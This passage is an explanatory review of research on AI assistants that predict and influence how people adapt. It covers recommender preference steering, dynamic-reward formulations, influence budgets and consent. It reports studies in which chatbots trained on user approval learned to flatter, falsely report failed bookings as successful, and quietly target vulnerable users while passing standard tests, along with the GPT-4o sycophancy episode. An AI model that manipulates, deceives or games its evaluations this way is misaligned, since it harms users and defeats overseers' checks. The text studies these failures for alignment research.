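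The agent trained with programmed partners, in simulations and in a game of air hockey between two robot arms. Each kind of partner changed strategy in its own consistent way. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) builds on the method by rewarding the agent for getting its partner to settle on one strategy, since a partner that keeps changing is hard to work with. Its tests were also in simulation.

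People react to the same robot in different ways, so a pattern of adaptation learned from one partner may not fit the next. Parekh and Losey (2022) address this in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* with an agent that learns several such patterns and uses recent encounters to infer which one fits its current partner. They tested the agent in two user studies, one with a game of tag and one with a tower-building task.

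Learning how people change removes some assumptions but requires much more data, because one encounter provides many examples of how a person acts but only one of how they change afterwards. Such training can take hundreds or thousands of encounters, which few participants would complete, so most of the training partners have to be programs. The developer then needs a human model again, now of how people change, and it can be wrong in the same way as a model of how they act.

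The network's summary can also leave out slow changes. If z depends only on the latest encounter, the agent cannot detect that a user has been getting slightly less careful every week, or predict that this will continue.

### Social norms as a model of adaptation

Strangers can adapt to each other quickly, for example when a driver and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same moment. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues tried to extract the norms that make this possible and give them to an AI agent.

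Their game has one player control a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Both start with 50 points and pay for speeding up or slowing down. The player who crosses first gains 50 points. A collision leaves the pedestrian with −150 and the vehicle with −100. From 3,456 crossings by 96 people, the researchers identified three features of successful encounters:

- **Outcome predictability:** it soon becomes clear who will cross first. The researchers measured this by the entropy of a network's forecast. If both orders of crossing and a collision are all equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If their chances are 90%, 8% and 2%, it is 0.54.
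- **Value alignment:** one player claims priority and the other gives way. The researchers expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism. In good encounters, the two angles quickly add up to about 90°.
- **Advantage awareness:** the player who is closer or faster usually goes first.

Yang and colleagues wrote these norms into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. They made three other agents in the same way: one whose instructions only described the task, one that first inferred the other player's intention, and one that prioritized avoiding collisions. Then 24 new participants played 18 crossings with each agent.

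The pair's combined score with the norm-based agent was nearly four times its score with the agent that knew only the task. It was also 51% higher than with the intention-inferring agent, 12% higher than with the cautious one, and 43% higher than when two people had played together in the earlier experiment.

The scoring makes the fourfold difference look larger than it is. A pair earns at most 150 points for crossing without a collision and loses 250 for a collision. If successful crossings average 130 points, a pair that never collides averages 130, and a pair that collides a quarter of the time averages 35. The 12% lead over the cautious agent is a better measure of what the norms add once an agent already avoids collisions.

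The study also found a weakness in behaviour cloning. When agents played each other, one trained only on the best human crossings did worse than one trained on all of them. Its training data included no crossings that went wrong, so it had not learned how to recover.

The norm-based agent responds to a person within a single crossing, which lasts about six seconds. The study deliberately left out what people might learn over many crossings. To keep the crossings independent, the researchers concealed who was playing whom, and participants in the final test didn't know that every opponent was an AI agent. If pedestrians learned that a certain kind of car always gave way, they might start stepping out in front of it, and norms taken from encounters between people would no longer describe their behavior. Testing this would require participants to know which agent they were facing and to meet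 it repeatedly.

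## Does planning for adaptation invite manipulation?

The table-carrying robot got more reward by guiding an adaptable partner to a better plan, and the experimenters had decided in advance which plan was better. Outside such experiments, an assistant's reward usually depends on what the user wants or says they like. An assistant that can predict how people change could get more reward by making the user easier to satisfy. But an assistant that ignores how people change serves them badly, for example by still showing doubtful suggestions to someone who no longer checks them.

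### How far does a fixed human policy protect people?

If the human model has no memory and a fixed goal, the assistant gains nothing by trying to change the model's habits or goal, because neither can change. The assistant can still change the situation, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues warned about rewarding their Minecraft assistant only for its own blocks.

Suppose 100 correct blocks remain and the two players build at the same speed, so that each would place 50. If the assistant first walls the builder in, losing 5 points, it can place all 100 itself. Ignoring discounting, its own reward rises from 50 to 95, while their combined reward falls from 100 to 95. The builder's policy doesn't change, but the builder can no longer reach the house. Sharing the reward removes this incentive. A discount factor of 0.95 would also remove it here, because the 50 extra blocks come so late that they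 are worth only about 1.4 points at the start.

A fixed human model with a memory gives the assistant more ways to influence it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences drifted, by a fixed rule, towards whatever seemed likely to bring them more enjoyment, given what the system had been showing them. Users with some preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement moved most of the simulated users away from their original preferences and towards a set of these more predictable ones. A recommender that looked only one step ahead did the same to a much smaller degree.

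The simulation was designed to reward steering, so it shows only that steering can happen. Still, it happened even though every simulated user followed a fixed rule. Fixing the human policy therefore protects only against changes that the human model cannot undergo. Real people can change in many more ways, and an assistant trained with a fixed human model has no reason to avoid causing those changes by accident.

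### Which version of the person counts?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem formally as a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In an assistance game, the goal θ stays the same for a whole episode. In this model, θ can change at every step, and it includes everything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next situation and the next θ after the assistant's action a. The reward R(s, a, s′; θ) can score the same event differently before and after the person changes, so the designer has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

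In their example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he starts out scores each showing at −100. The first showing turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. Doing nothing scores 0 and returns him to his original state. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Who does the scoring | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
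| Bob as he is at each step | 0 | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | +1,000 |

Converting Bob is worthwhile whenever there are at least three steps if he scores each step as it happens, and even with one step if he scores everything at the end.

Most people would side with the original Bob, but they couldn't justify that choice from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. If the action were a piano lesson, which a child hates at first and later loves, many parents would trust the later judgement.

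Always using the earliest preferences also causes problems. If Bob had started as a believer, the assistant would keep him a believer, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would then rate that life at −10 per step.

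Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each:

| What the assistant aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfy their final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Satisfy their initial preferences | People get locked into them |
| Satisfy the preferences they would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help them improve on those, and may still influence them |
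| Satisfy current preferences without altering how they develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Satisfy current preferences one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays at once, and the assistant is less capable |
| Satisfy one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still push people away from it |
| Be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

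They argue that recommender systems trained on long-term clicks come closest to the first objective, and that chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished replies come closest to the second. The examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. But these failures occur even though the analysis assumes that the assistant knows exactly what the person prefers and how that will change, so a better human model would not solve the problem.

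Making the assistant plan less far ahead would not be enough to prevent manipulation. It would remove the incentive for influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but not for clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and only later makes users stop trusting the recommendations. Planning further ahead would give the assistant an incentive to avoid clickbait.

### Training on simulated users' approval

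An assistant can learn to manipulate people without explicitly planning for how they adapt. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained chatbots on approval and disapproval from simulated users, which were language models with fixed instructions. The conversations were about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics, and the chatbot spoke only once or twice in each. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and some, for example, approved when the chatbot supported a harmful wish.

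The main starting model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well. Within a few rounds, it learned to flatter, mislead or encourage users where this brought approval. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of booking.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of users exploitable. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else, so its average behaviour looked fine. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change.

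The safeguards had mixed results:

- Adding safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

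The simulated users followed the same rule throughout, so the chatbot learned to exploit a fixed human policy. It could do this because its reward came from the users it was trying to influence. Williams and colleagues had no real participants, partly for ethical reasons, so their study does not show how many real users would reward the same behaviour.

### What is known about real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing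 the update three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem but does not blame them alone. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

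The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of these effects received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have already adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret.

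Training does not necessarily pass on this pattern in full. The researchers used a preference model, which predicts the replies people will favour, to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite such behaviour. Choosing this way did not make the risky replies much more or less common.

These data come from people who chose to leave a rating, and Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation. The data can show that users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them, but not whether an assistant gradually changed its users or got better ratings by doing so.

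### Rewarding the true goal

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people, because the reward depends on the person's true goal, not their feedback. This works in Minecraft, where a wrong block lowers the score by a point whether or not the builder notices it. In the version they outline for chatbots, a judge that is given the task would assign a low score to a false report of success, even if the simulated user accepted it.

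But somebody has to specify the true goal during training, which is possible for a house plan or a set of software tests but not for a wish that the user is still forming. The game also holds the goal constant. If a real user changes their mind for good reasons, an assistant that relies on this assumption will keep serving the old goal.

After training, the assistant also has to infer the goal from what the user does. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a user wants a certain feature, and asks. Its human model predicts that 90% of people who want the feature will say yes, and 10% of those who don't. A yes therefore raises its estimate to 90%. But if 60% of real users who don't want the feature also say yes, perhaps out of politeness, the estimate should rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. The assistant is then too confident that the user wants the feature, when its own question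 may have suggested the idea. A shared reward does not correct this, because the mistake is in the human model.

### Limiting how much people change

Another approach is to penalise the assistant for changing people. In the recommender study, Carroll and colleagues scored the same recommendations by the users' current preferences, by their initial ones, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They called preference changes under random recommendations "natural". They then trained a recommender to do well on all three scores.

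| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty largely prevented the steering but reduced engagement (first column) by 30%. The penalised recommender was even less engaging than the one that looked only one step ahead, so a company that earns money from engagement has a reason to omit the penalty.

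To get these figures, the researchers also assumed that the developer knows exactly how users change. When they trained recommenders on a user model learned from recordings, that model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total over the three columns at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was 15.15, close to the true total of 15.52. The learned model ranked the two correctly but was much less accurate about the one that steered people, probably because steering led them into situations that were rare in the recordings.

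Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a budget for influence. At each step t, they compare the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δₜ = distance( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

Each Δₜ must stay below one limit, which prevents sudden changes, and their sum must stay below a second limit. If a developer estimated these expectations by averaging over many users, the targeting that Williams and colleagues found could stay within the budget, because a shift of 10 units in 2% of users moves the average by only 0.2.

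Choosing a baseline is harder. Random recommendations are only a rough guide to how people would develop without a recommender. For a teaching assistant, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor, since a tutor who left students unchanged would have failed. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for someone with an addiction, because their existing preferences may already reflect harm. A limit on distance from the baseline treats recovery and an equally large decline as the same amount of influence.

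### Asking for consent

People often agree to let others change them, as when they see a therapist or hire a coach. Consent might therefore distinguish the piano lesson from the conspiracy theory, but people can object only to influence they notice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalised AI advice changed what participants did but did not detectably change how they evaluated the AI, although one form of personalisation made them feel more influenced. People who absorbed a biased algorithm's errors had also underestimated its effect on them.

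Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that pointing out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during a conversation can reduce a language model's influence. In their study, 488 people sought advice from a model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective, and an interface showed some of them these warnings as they talked.

Even a fully informed person may answer differently at different times. One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions is that the person endorses what happened when they look back on it with their final preferences. Bob the believer would endorse it, so Kanwal and Tran combine this condition with limits on influence.

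Asking in advance has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has her consent for either course, and it can't stay neutral by doing nothing, because refusing to order the food means siding with the earlier Alice.
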